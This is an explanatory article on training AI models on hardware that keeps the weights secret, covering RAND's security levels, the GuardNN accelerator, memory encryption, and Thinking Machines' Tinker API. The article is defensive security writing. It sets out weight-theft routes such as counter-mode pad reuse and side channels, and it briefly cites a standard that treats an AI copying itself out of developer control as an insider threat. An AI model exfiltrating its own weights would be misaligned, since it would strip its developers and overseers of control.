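# Hardware that trains AI models without exposing their weights

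## What a training step does with weights, and what "unreadable" can mean

An AI model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what it does. Anyone who copies them can run the model privately, remove its safeguards or train it further. Hardware that trains a model without exposing its weights would carry out all the training while giving no person or program a way to read the resulting weights.

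Interest in such hardware comes mostly from fear of theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American policy research organization RAND (2024) compared the costs of training and running models. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who has the weights pays only the running cost. RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, whose weights had already leaked and could not be recovered.

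Cryptographers have long used hardware security modules, which hold secret keys and sign or decrypt messages with them on request but have no command that outputs a key. RAND recommended that engineers develop something similar for model weights, with an interface for inference, which means running a finished model. A device for training would have to do more, because training repeatedly rewrites every weight, whereas a key stays the same however often the module uses it.

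### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly to shrink that error. A model consists of layers, and the heavy work in a typical layer is one multiplication by a matrix of weights:

`h_out = f(W h_in)`

Here `h_in` is the list of numbers that enters the layer, `W` is the weight matrix, and `f` is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The values `h_in` and `h_out` are activations, the intermediate results of the computation. In the forward pass, an accelerator (a chip built for this kind of arithmetic) reads `W` and computes `h_out` for one layer after another. The software then compares the final output with the desired one and computes a single number for the error, `L`.

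The backward pass runs the other way, from the last layer to the first. At each layer the accelerator already has `∂L/∂h_out`, the rate at which the error changes as each output of the layer changes. It multiplies this by the slope of `f` to get a list of numbers `δ`, and then computes two products:

`∂L/∂W = δ h_inᵀ`

`∂L/∂h_in = Wᵀ δ`

The top line gives the gradient of the weights, which shows how to change them. The bottom line sends the error back to the preceding layer, which requires the accelerator to read `W` again. Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in a University of Washington lecture, count both products to derive a common rule of thumb that training takes about 6PD arithmetic operations for P parameters and D training tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward pass. But in the first layer the two passes take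 equal work, because there is no earlier layer to send the error to.

Last comes the update. In its plainest form it is

`W ← W − η ∂L/∂W`

where the learning rate `η` is a small number that sets the size of the change.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has a single weight of 0.5, the input is 2 and the desired output is 3. Let `f` leave numbers unchanged, and let the error be half the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs. The forward pass gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. The error changes with the output at a rate of 1 − 3 = −2, so the gradient of the weight is −2 × 2 = −4, and the signal sent back is 0.5 × −2 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9. The same input now produces 1.8, which is closer to 3.

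A circuit cannot run a training step unless it can use the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, states that inference needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights. The paper mentions homomorphic encryption, a way of doing arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but judges it too immature for the scale and speed that inference requires. Training includes everything that inference does and adds the backward pass and the update, so the machine must hold the weights either in the clear or in an encoded form that still allows multiplication. Whether the weights are "unreadable" therefore depends on who besides the circuit can obtain them.

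### How much there is to hide, and where it sits

Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of mid-2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, so one trillion is a fair size for an example. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model of that size takes up 2 terabytes (TB).

Training needs far more room. Developers commonly replace the plain update above with a rule named Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (the momentum) and one of the gradient's square (the variance). *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on the memory that training consumes, gives the count that the field still uses:

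| Item | Bytes per parameter | One trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB |
| Gradients at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB |
| Second copy of the weights at 32 bits | 4 | 4 TB |
| Momentum at 32 bits | 4 | 4 TB |
| Variance at 32 bits | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB |

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) follows the same convention, but the total can vary. *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024) reports that Meta accumulated gradients at 32 bits when it trained Llama 3, which raises the total to 18 bytes per parameter by the same arithmetic. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to 7 bytes, or 5 if the software discards each gradient as soon as it has used it. A trillion-parameter model would then need 5 to 7 TB.

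Some of these terabytes are more useful to a thief than others. The 32-bit and 16-bit copies each contain the complete model, so stealing the 2 TB 16-bit copy is enough. Gradients and running averages describe only changes to the weights. But someone who knew the starting weights and saw every later update could add them up to get the finished model, so a design that hides `W` but publishes each change to it protects very little. The model's size does help the defender, because a connection capped at one megabyte per second would need about 23 days to carry 2 TB. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such caps, with some calling them incredibly useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

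A working cluster holds the weights in several places at once. Disks store checkpoints, the saved copies that training can resume from after a fault. During training, the weights, gradients and averages occupy the memory attached to each accelerator. Small blocks of this data move into memory on the chip itself, then into registers, the tiny cells that feed the arithmetic circuits.

Weights also travel between chips, because no single accelerator can hold a large model in training. *ZeRO* reports that GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights took only 3 gigabytes, yet developers using the standard software of the time could not train the model on a GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory. A model whose training state takes 16 TB would need 160 accelerators with 100 gigabytes each just to hold it. Developers therefore split the model into pieces, and the chips exchange those pieces as they work. In one routine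 operation, the all-gather, each chip collects pieces of a matrix from all the others to assemble the whole. With N chips, each receives (N − 1)/N of the matrix over the links, which is nearly all of it when N is large.

According to *SeDA* (2025), a proposal for a secure accelerator, conventional designs risk theft from off-chip memory and the communication lines. Encryption can protect both, as it already protects disks. But the writer elsiejang1 explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that while data "at rest" on a disk and "in transit" on a network can stay encrypted, in ordinary computing the processor has to decrypt data "in use". The operating system, the cloud provider's administrative tools and anyone who controls them can then read the memory.

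### Three meanings of "unreadable"

People who call weights unreadable may have any of three different things in mind.

"Unreadable" can mean that no command returns the weights. An ordinary accelerator doesn't meet this definition, because its host, the computer that sends it data and commands, can copy the contents of the accelerator's memory. A chip could meet it if its designers left out every instruction that sends weights off the chip, or if the chip encrypted the weights before sending them.

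"Unreadable" can also mean that no physical attack recovers the weights. Here the attacker has the machine on a bench, or is at least standing next to it, and can tap the wires, remove the memory or measure the chip's emissions. Leaving out the command that reads the weights doesn't prevent these attacks, because they don't use it.

The last meaning of "unreadable" is that nobody can compute the weights from what the system outputs. The one-weight layer above offers no such protection. Anyone who supplies the input 2 and sees the output 1 can divide to get the weight, 0.5. Anyone who sees an error of −2 enter the layer and −1 leave it can do the same. A full matrix is hardly safer if `f` leaves numbers unchanged, because an input of a single 1 among zeros makes the layer output one column of `W`. The calculation is much harder for real models, which stack many layers with less convenient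 functions between them. In all of these cases, the chip is working as designed.

A machine can meet one of these standards and fail the others, and security requirements often cover them unevenly. RAND's conditions for protected computing at its second-highest level, as elsiejang1 summarizes them, include protection against physical attack, an encryption key that never leaves the protected area, and audited code that releases only the model's response. These conditions cover commands and physical access but not what an attacker could work out from the responses, which RAND addresses separately, for example by limiting the number of queries. None of the three standards prevents distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the old one's outputs without obtaining, or perhaps needing, the original weights.

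A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose data should be inaccessible to the machine's operating system and operator. The hardware also disables debugging tools that could monitor or alter a program running inside it.

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about what it is and what software it runs. The manufacturer builds the signing key into the chip, so a remote customer can check the statement before sending anything secret.

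A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing, power use or radio emission, that varies with secret data. An attacker who measures it may recover the secret without issuing any forbidden command. Measuring most side channels requires equipment near the machine, so they are grouped with physical attacks. But a remote user can measure response times, so RAND's highest security level calls for inference to always take the same time. Side channels were among the threats on which RAND's 32 interviewees differed most.

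### Who might take the weights

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover. Attackers range from lone outside hackers to state intelligence services. A disgruntled researcher is a separate threat, because they may have only modest skill at breaking in but already have access. The machine's operator, often a cloud company that does not own the model, is another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the model's owner should not have to trust that company. They add that owners of dangerous models may want to keep the weights out of their own direct reach from the first day of training.

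The remaining candidate is the model itself. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat an AI system that tries to copy itself out of the developer's control as a distinct form of insider threat. Their draft has no measures specific to this threat yet, but they expect defenses against states to address much of it.

RAND's 2024 report also introduced the security levels, SL1 to SL5, that AI developers and governments now use to discuss these threats. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions and renames the levels WSL1 to WSL5, with a W for weights, to distinguish them from a new scale for research secrets.

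| Level | Attacker it should stop | Upper size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates; insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but far more access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
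| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's wording is weaker for the higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system thwarts most operations.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for anyone. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that builders could now use proven technologies to construct SL5 facilities for running finished models, if users accept fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. SL5 for training is further off. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes pilot facilities that would run models but not pretrain them, followed by full-scale construction. Thiergart and colleagues include training in their draft standard, which calls for security features that current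 accelerators lack, and they aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

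## An accelerator whose instructions never output weights in the clear

A hardware security module uses a cryptographic key on its owner's behalf without ever outputting the key. Like RAND, contributors to an online forum on AI safety have proposed an equivalent for model weights. They add that a developer could install the device on a customer's premises if it also withstood physical attack. A reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk pointed out in a comment that no equivalent exists for weights, and that companies struggle to use hardware security modules correctly even for keys.

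The forum discussion also names two common ways secure hardware fails. Some designers seal a key inside a box that will decrypt anything the user sends it, so a thief with access to the box doesn't need the key. Others put so much software inside, such as a web server or a complete Java system, that an attacker can find a bug and take control of the box. An accelerator is prone to both failures because it runs whatever calculations the host sends and depends on a lot of software to organize them.

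*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest published design for an accelerator that avoids these failures by restricting its instructions. Hua and colleagues presented a revised version at a chip-design conference in July 2022. They observe that the software is complicated but the chip's instruction set is simple. Google's first TPU, for example, had only about a dozen instructions, of which five were important. GuardNN therefore leaves the software on an untrusted host and limits what its instructions can make the accelerator do. The host's software could also be put inside a trusted execution environment, but the user would then have to trust all of that software and the link between the host and the accelerator.

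In this scenario, a remote user owns both the model and the data and rents a machine from someone they don't trust. The user trusts the accelerator and its manufacturer. An attacker may control the host, the network and even the memory chips next to the accelerator.

### One session, instruction by instruction

A session begins with `GetPK`, which returns a certificate and the public key that matches the accelerator's built-in private key. The user can check the certificate to tell a genuine accelerator from a host program that imitates one.

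`InitSession` then establishes a session key shared by the accelerator and the user. The two exchange public values through the host, and each combines the other's value with its own secret number to compute the key. The host sees both public values but cannot work out the key from them. The accelerator also erases all earlier keys and data, resets its counters and generates a new key for encrypting its memory. At this point the user can also turn on integrity checking, which detects tampering.

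`SetWeight` loads the user's weights, which arrive encrypted with the session key. The accelerator decrypts them, re-encrypts them with its memory key and stores them in external memory chips. `SetInput` does the same for inputs, including training examples.

The host's software then issues the compute instructions, choosing which matrices to multiply, in what order, and where in memory to put the results. In training, these instructions cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. Data is in the clear only inside the accelerator, which encrypts everything it writes back to outside memory.

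`ExportOutput` reads a result from memory, decrypts it and re-encrypts it with the session key, so that only the user can open it. `SignOutput` then signs hashes (short fingerprints that change if the data changes) of the input, the weights, the output and the whole sequence of instructions. The user can compare the signed hashes with the expected ones to check that the host ran the right calculation.

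Suppose the machine's operator wants the weights and can send any instructions in any order. If the operator tells the accelerator to write the weights to memory, it writes them encrypted with the memory key, which never leaves the accelerator. If the operator calls `ExportOutput` on the weights, the accelerator outputs them encrypted with the session key, which the operator doesn't have. The operator could also pose as a new user and open a session, but `InitSession` wipes the old memory key, which makes the weights left in memory unreadable to everyone. No instruction outputs secret data in the clear, so no combination of instructions does either.

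Because GuardNN's instructions never output weights in the clear, Hua and colleagues can treat secrecy separately from correctness. In a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor, a program may output secrets unencrypted. An attacker who alters the program can make it print them, so the hardware has to protect the program's integrity to keep anything secret. If a GuardNN accelerator runs the wrong instructions, its results are wrong but still encrypted. Users who care only about secrecy can therefore leave integrity checking off and avoid its overhead.

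An operator can still see how long each instruction takes and which memory addresses the accelerator reads. Hua and colleagues argue that neither depends on the secret values, because a typical network performs the same operations on every input. They make an exception for accelerators with dynamic pruning, which skip parts of the calculation depending on the data. This exception matters more now than it did in 2020 because many large language models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their component networks. An observer who sees the addresses could learn which ones.

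### Protecting the memory outside the chip

The first TPU had 24 megabytes of memory on the chip itself, far too little for a large model, so GuardNN's secrecy depends on how well it encrypts the memory outside. It uses a standard method, counter mode:

`C = P ⊕ AES_K(address, version)`

`P` is a block of data, `C` is its encrypted form, and `K` is the memory key. AES, a widely used cipher, turns the block's address and a version number into a string of random-looking bits called the pad. `⊕` (XOR) compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same pad again restores the data. The accelerator can compute the pad while it waits for the data to arrive from memory, so decryption adds little delay.

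Counter mode is safe only if the accelerator never uses a pad twice. The address makes the pad differ from block to block, and the version number, which goes up with every write, makes it differ over time. Training depends heavily on the version number, because each step overwrites the same addresses with slightly different weights. If the number did not change, an attacker could XOR copies of the encrypted weights from before and after an update. The pads would cancel out, revealing exactly which bits had changed. An attacker who already knew the starting weights could then read the new ones.

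*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a pad can leak when several neighboring blocks share it. Neural networks contain many zeros, and XORing a block of zeros with the pad gives the pad itself. For example, if the pad is 1011, the blocks 0000, 0110 and 0000 are encrypted as 1011, 1101 and 1011. The attacker guesses that the most common value, 1011, is an encrypted zero block and therefore the pad, then recovers the remaining block as 1101 ⊕ 1011 = 0110. GuardNN avoids this attack by including the address of each 128-bit block in the calculation of its pad.

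Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from changing the memory. To detect changes, the accelerator can store a short message authentication code (MAC) with each block. It computes the MAC from the encrypted data, the address and the version number using a secret key. When it reads the block, it recomputes the MAC and compares it with the stored one. An attacker without the key cannot make a valid MAC for altered data, but they can carry out a replay attack by putting back an old block with its old version number and MAC, which still match.

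The usual defense against replay is a hash tree. The processor computes codes for groups of version numbers, then codes for groups of those codes, and so on up to a single root that it keeps on the chip. An old version number would not match the root. But each read from memory may now require several more. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), a companion paper on memory protection, reports that Intel's SGX, an early trusted execution environment, kept a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes of data, which alone added 11% to storage and bandwidth. An 8-byte authentication code for the same 64 bytes adds another 12.5%, not counting the tree.

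According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), later server processors replaced SGX's scheme with a simpler one to avoid such costs when protecting terabytes of memory. Under the simpler scheme, identical data produces identical ciphertext, which researchers have exploited by tapping the memory connection.

An accelerator for neural networks can avoid most of the overhead because it uses memory in a regular pattern. An ordinary program may write to any address any number of times, so the processor has to record a version number for each block. An accelerator typically works through the network layer by layer and writes all the outputs of a layer the same number of times. The whole layer can then share one version number, which the accelerator can derive from a few counters on the chip.

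GuardNN has one counter for inputs and another for the compute instructions that have written activations since the current input arrived. When the fifth such instruction runs on the third input, every block it writes gets the version (3, 5). That pair never recurs under the same memory key. A third counter increases when the weights change. Gradients are stored at different addresses from activations, so they can use the same version numbers without repeating an encryption pad.

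According to *MgX*, any such scheme must use a new version number for each write to an address, and on a later read the accelerator must be able to determine the number used for the latest write. If it can determine that number from its own counters, it stores no version numbers in outside memory for an attacker to roll back. Stale data then fails the authentication check, and the hash tree is unnecessary.

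GuardNN's one departure from this is that the host supplies the version numbers for reading activations, through an instruction named `SetReadCTR`, because the host's software already knows the schedule. A false number makes the accelerator decrypt with the wrong pad and obtain noise. It cannot make the accelerator reuse a pad, because the accelerator's own counters number all the writes. If the user has turned on integrity checking, the signed hash covers the host's instructions and their arguments, so it would reveal the false number afterwards.

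The authentication codes still have to be stored in external memory. But the GuardNN prototype's accelerator writes 512 bytes at a time, so one code can cover 512 bytes instead of 64.

### What the prototype and the simulations measured

Hua and colleagues tested GuardNN in two ways, only one of which involved training. They built a prototype by adding encryption and the new instructions to an open-source accelerator, and ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. With encryption but no integrity checking, the prototype ran inference on four image-recognition networks at most 3.1% slower than the original accelerator. Most of the slowdown came from having only three encryption engines, and a fourth would have reduced the maximum to 1.9%. Setting up the session keys took 23 milliseconds, and loading the weights of VGG, one of the four networks, took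 another 43 milliseconds.

The prototype requires trust in about 21,800 lines of code, made up of 9,000 for the original accelerator, 8,300 for the protection and 4,500 for the new instructions. Hua and colleagues estimate that the equivalent figure for a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor is in the millions. The design is therefore a good solution to the problem of having too much software to trust. However, the FPGA could not securely attest to its own configuration, so the prototype shows that the instructions work but not that a remote user could rely on this particular device.

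For training, the evidence comes from a simulation of a single accelerator modeled on the first TPU, with 16 gigabytes of outside memory. It covered eight networks, including the language model BERT. Hua and colleagues compared full protection, meaning encryption and integrity checking together, with a conventional scheme of Intel's:

| Average over the simulated networks | Conventional protection | GuardNN |
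|---|---|---|
| Extra memory traffic, inference | 35.3% | 2.4% |
| Extra memory traffic, training | 37.8% | 2.3% |
| Running time relative to no protection, inference | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Running time relative to no protection, training | 1.29 | 1.07 |

GuardNN slowed simulated training by about 7% on average, or about 5% with encryption alone. The paper's text prints these overheads as "1.07%" and "1.05%", but they must be ratios, because the chart shows running time relative to an unprotected accelerator, and the table lists 1.05× for VGG, described elsewhere in the text as a 5% overhead. *MgX* reports less than 1% overhead for a similar method on a different simulated accelerator.

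A 7% slowdown would be small for a frontier developer, but the simulated machine is far smaller than a frontier cluster. Its 16 gigabytes of memory would hold the training state of a one-billion-parameter model, at 16 bytes per parameter. A trillion-parameter model would need a thousand such accelerators, and they would have to exchange weights continually. GuardNN has a secure channel to the user but no instruction for sending data to another accelerator. Accelerators with faster memory would also need more encryption hardware. Hua and colleagues estimate that 344 small encryption engines could keep up with the first TPU's memory while adding 0.3% to the chip's area and 1.8% to its power use. The third-generation TPU moves data about 26 times as fast, so it would need about 26 times as much encryption hardware.

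Hua and colleagues treat the structure of the network, such as the number and size of its layers, as public, though a developer may regard it as a trade secret. They also treat leaks through power use and radio emission, which can reveal weights, as out of scope, and say that GuardNN would need further countermeasures against them.

### Later designs

Much of the work since GuardNN has gone into reducing the overhead of memory protection, and two designs from 2026 do this for inference. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues' design can cover all of a finished model's weights with a single authentication code small enough to stay on the chip. The simplest way to combine the codes of all the blocks in a layer is to XOR them, but XOR gives the same result in any order, so an attacker could swap blocks unnoticed. Xuan and colleagues prevent this by including each block's position in its code. During training,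 the weights change at every step, so the single code would have to change too.

*Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (Xuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to plan security checks before the calculation starts, which is possible because the order of operations in inference is known in advance. Compared with earlier secure designs, this cut the memory traffic for security data by 91.2%. The design is for inference, but the method may also work for training, since most training steps follow a fixed order too.

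*TensorTEE* (2024) addresses the training of large language models. It simulates an ordinary processor and an accelerator working together under protection, and reports an overhead of only 2.1% compared with unprotected training. That is the most encouraging figure for training at present, though like GuardNN's, it comes from a simulator. Unlike GuardNN, the design also includes part of the host processor in the trusted area.

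### Hiding the weights from the user as well

GuardNN protects only a user who already owns the weights. That suits a company renting machines from a cloud provider, but not a developer who wants to keep a dangerous model out of its own employees' reach, or a cloud service where one company supplies the model and another the data. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) note in *ASCEND-CC* that models and data often come from parties who distrust each other, whereas GuardNN treats them as belonging to a single user.

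GuardNN as published protects the weights from outsiders, but it doesn't stop the user from exporting them. The user holds the session key, and `ExportOutput` encrypts whatever it reads for that user. The published description doesn't limit which parts of memory the instruction may read, and no limit is needed when the user is trusted. A training service would use the same instruction to deliver the finished weights.

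The accelerator would first need to encrypt the weights with a key that no user holds, and encrypt checkpoints so that only approved accelerators could load them. It could also generate the starting weights with a built-in random number generator, which GuardNN already includes for making keys. If a user supplied the starting weights, the data and every instruction, they could repeat the training on ordinary chips and get much the same model, although they would have to pay for the training again.

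The accelerator would also need a rule about which data may leave, and that rule would have to track data through the calculation. Forbidding `ExportOutput` to read the addresses that contain weights would not be enough, because the user could have the accelerator add zero to the weights and save the sum at another address as an "output".

*DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes an accelerator that restricts output in this way to protect training data instead of weights. It considers hospitals that train a shared model on their own machines and send out only gradients, using an application that someone else wrote and that might secretly send out patient records. The accelerator attaches a one-byte tag to every 512 bytes of data and treats the results of all ordinary calculations as sensitive. Only a special instruction, which adds random noise, can produce data with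 a tag that permits release. A second instruction checks that the values were small enough for the noise to mask any one hospital's contribution, and a counter limits how many rounds of results may leave.

The application can run any program, and the tags still determine what data can get out. Sanjaya and colleagues rejected wiring a complete training algorithm into the chip because it would make the accelerator much harder to program and require extensive redesign. In simulations of four accelerators, the tags and checks slowed training by 0.2% or less on average. If this carried over to weights, tracking the data would slow training very little.

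The method of Sanjaya and colleagues carries over only partly to hiding weights. They trust the host, where a privileged program generates the noise and makes the final decision on each release. A design with an untrusted host would have to move both jobs onto the accelerator. Their method also doesn't work on GPUs, because the tags cannot follow GPU caches and data movements. And a tag that marked everything computed from the weights would mark nearly everything in a training step, including the activations, the gradients and the error. Developers need at least some of these numbers to see whether training is going well. Sanjaya and colleagues can decide what is safe to release because they use differential privacy, a mathematical definition that limits how much an output can depend on any one person's or hospital's data. Hiding weights requires a comparable rule for error figures and sample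 outputs, since even permitted outputs can reveal weights.

Integrity checking would no longer be optional, because an untrusted user who can read some results has a reason to corrupt the calculation so that those results contain weights. Counter mode makes this easier for anyone who can reach the memory, because flipping a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data. The signed record of instructions would also be much less useful, since `SignOutput` only lets the user check afterward whether the host ran the right program. If the user is untrusted, the accelerator has to check the program itself and block a wrong one before any output leaves.

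## Training a model through a few remote commands

A user could run the training program on their own computer and send only a few fixed commands to the machine that holds the secret weights. If the machine accepts nothing else, it has no user program to check. Tinker, a commercial service launched by the American company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, already works this way. It offers fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model further training. The user's program runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU, while the company's GPUs hold the model and do the heavy arithmetic.

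Four commands do most of the work:

| Command | What the service does |
|---|---|
| `forward_backward` | Runs the forward and backward passes on the user's examples and adds up the gradients |
| `optim_step` | Updates the weights with those gradients, using Adam |
| `sample` | Generates text from the model |
| `save_state` | Stores a checkpoint on the company's disks and returns its path |

A year later the four commands had not changed. By then, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), customers could use them on models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Baseten, another provider, also has a `forward_backward` command, and Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* documents a third version.

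### One supervised step and one reinforcement learning step

In supervised training, the user supplies the text that the model should learn to produce. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the user sends the text twice, shifted by one position:

```
text = prompt + answer

SEND      forward_backward(
              input  = text without its last token,
              target = text without its first token,
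              mask   = 0 for prompt tokens, 1 for answer tokens,
              loss   = "cross_entropy")
RECEIVE   log-probability of each target token; total loss

SEND      optim_step(learning_rate = 0.0001)
RECEIVE   confirmation
```

The mask restricts training to the answer. (Tinker's name for the mask is "weights", but it is unrelated to the model's weights.) A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave a token. The cross-entropy loss is minus the sum of the answer tokens' log-probabilities. If the answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the log-probabilities are −0.69 and −1.39, and the loss is 2.08.

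The service keeps the gradients until `optim_step` uses them. Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient* reference page mentions gradients among the results of `forward_backward`, but the lab's *Tinker Documentation* lists only log-probabilities and the loss. The difference would matter for secret weights, since gradients can reveal far more about them than log-probabilities and the loss.

In reinforcement learning, the user has no target text. The model writes several answers, and the user's program scores them:

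```
SEND      sample(prompt, number = 4)
RECEIVE   4 answers; log-probability of each token (old_logp)

LOCAL     reward    = score(answer), for each answer
          advantage = reward − average reward

SEND      forward_backward(for each answer:
              input      = prompt + answer, without its last token,
              target     = prompt + answer, without its first token,
              logprobs   = 0 for prompt tokens, old_logp for the rest,
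              advantages = 0 for prompt tokens, advantage for the rest,
              loss       = "importance_sampling")
RECEIVE   new log-probability of each token; total loss

SEND      optim_step(learning_rate = 0.0001)
RECEIVE   confirmation

SEND      save_weights_and_get_sampling_client()
RECEIVE   a handle for sampling from the updated model
```

Suppose the prompt is a math problem and only one of the four answers is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

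The user returns the old log-probabilities because the model in training may no longer give each token the same probability as the model that generated it. The service corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.25, the ratio is 1.25. In the correct answer, where the advantage is 0.75, that token contributes 1.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.94 to the total that training tries to increase.

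The scoring program stays on the user's computer. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions*, the server rejects any reinforcement learning request that contains fields other than targets, log-probabilities and advantages. Researchers have still done varied work within these limits. Before the public launch, a Princeton group trained models to prove theorems, and a Berkeley group ran its own training loop with several agents that used tools over many turns.

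### Training on a loss that the service never receives

Tinker has a short list of built-in losses, and researchers often want others. The obvious solution would be to let them upload their own code, which would then run next to the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* explains how Tinker avoids this. The method relies on the chain rule of calculus. If a loss `L` depends on the model only through the log-probabilities `ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …`, then

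`∂L/∂W = g₁ ∂ℓ₁/∂W + g₂ ∂ℓ₂/∂W + …`, where `gᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ`

The service first runs a forward pass and returns the log-probabilities. The user's computer calculates the loss and its slope `gᵢ` with respect to each log-probability `ℓᵢ`, then sends the slopes back. The service then runs `forward_backward` on a stand-in loss, the sum of each `gᵢ` times its `ℓᵢ`. For example, suppose the user's loss is the square of a single log-probability that currently equals −2. The slope there is 2 × (−2) = −4, so the user sends −4. The stand-in loss, −4ℓ, has the same slope and therefore gives the same gradient for every weight.

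Researchers can use this method to train on human preferences, where a typical loss compares the log-probabilities of a preferred answer and a rejected one. Because of the extra forward pass, a training step requires 1.5 times as much arithmetic as it would with a built-in loss and can take up to three times as long.

An accelerator could restrict its commands to offer only the stand-in loss and still train a model on any differentiable loss that depends on log-probabilities alone. It could not handle a loss that depends directly on the model's activations, such as a penalty for some internal pattern. These commands also don't meet all the needs of pretraining a model from scratch.

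Tinker is also much weaker evidence about how far chips can be restricted than about how far users can be. GuardNN restricts what the accelerator can do, whereas Tinker restricts only what a customer can request. Tinker's four commands run on ordinary programmable GPUs, for which the company's engineers have written specialized kernels (small GPU programs).

### How Tinker differs from unreadable hardware

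Tinker doesn't train the full weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original matrix `W` unchanged and trains two thin matrices, `A` and `B`, whose scaled product the software adds to it:

`W_new = W + (α/r) B A`

If `W` is a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix and `r` = 32, then `A` has 32 rows and `B` has 32 columns. Together they contain 640,000 numbers, compared with 100 million in `W`. `α` only sets the scale.

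Thinking Machines chose LoRA because it lets many customers' training runs share the same GPUs, which lowers the cost. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially reinforcement learning. LoRA would also explain the factor of 1.5 above. In full training, the backward pass is about two-thirds of the work, so a second forward pass would add only a third. With `W` frozen, the service can skip nearly all of the weight-gradient computation. The forward and backward passes then take about equal work, so a second forward pass would add about half.

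The add-on matrices are small enough to steal quickly, even under a cap on outgoing data. Example checkpoints in the documentation take up 88 to 306 megabytes. At one megabyte per second, a thief could copy out the largest in about five minutes, compared with 23 days for a trillion-parameter model. But the add-on is useless without the base model, so a cap could still protect the combination if the base model stayed secret.

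Most models on Tinker have public weights, and customers can usually download whatever they have trained. On November 5, 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced an exception, a model of 594 billion parameters with closed weights. Customers could fine-tune and sample it immediately, but they could not download checkpoints. The company planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety tests. In the meantime, the model was "unreadable" in the first of the three senses, because customers could train it but no command would give them its weights.

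But this restriction applied only to customers. Thinking Machines Lab runs the servers and can read the base models, the add-on matrices and the training data. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow it to review customers' content automatically or by hand. The company promises not to train its own models on that content, but nothing in the hardware enforces the promise. An intruder who took control of the servers could also bypass the four commands.

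Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) treats the operator's access as an advantage. It describes hosted fine-tuning as a stage between letting people run a model and giving them its weights. The operator can watch how customers use the model and revoke their access, although fine-tuning gives customers more scope for misuse than inference alone. Hardware that shut out the operator completely would make this monitoring harder.

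### Research that needs more than these commands

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated in October 2025 that most research at AI companies could go through such an interface, with interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as the main exception. Outside researchers' needs follow a similar pattern. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access they need. They sorted it into five kinds, which compare with Tinker's commands as follows:

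| Kind of access | Examples | Available through Tinker's commands? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Outputs, probabilities of tokens | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Supervised, reinforcement learning, custom losses | Yes, with LoRA |
| Inspecting | Weights, activations, gradients | Only the trained add-on, by download |
| Modifying | Changing weights or activations directly | No |
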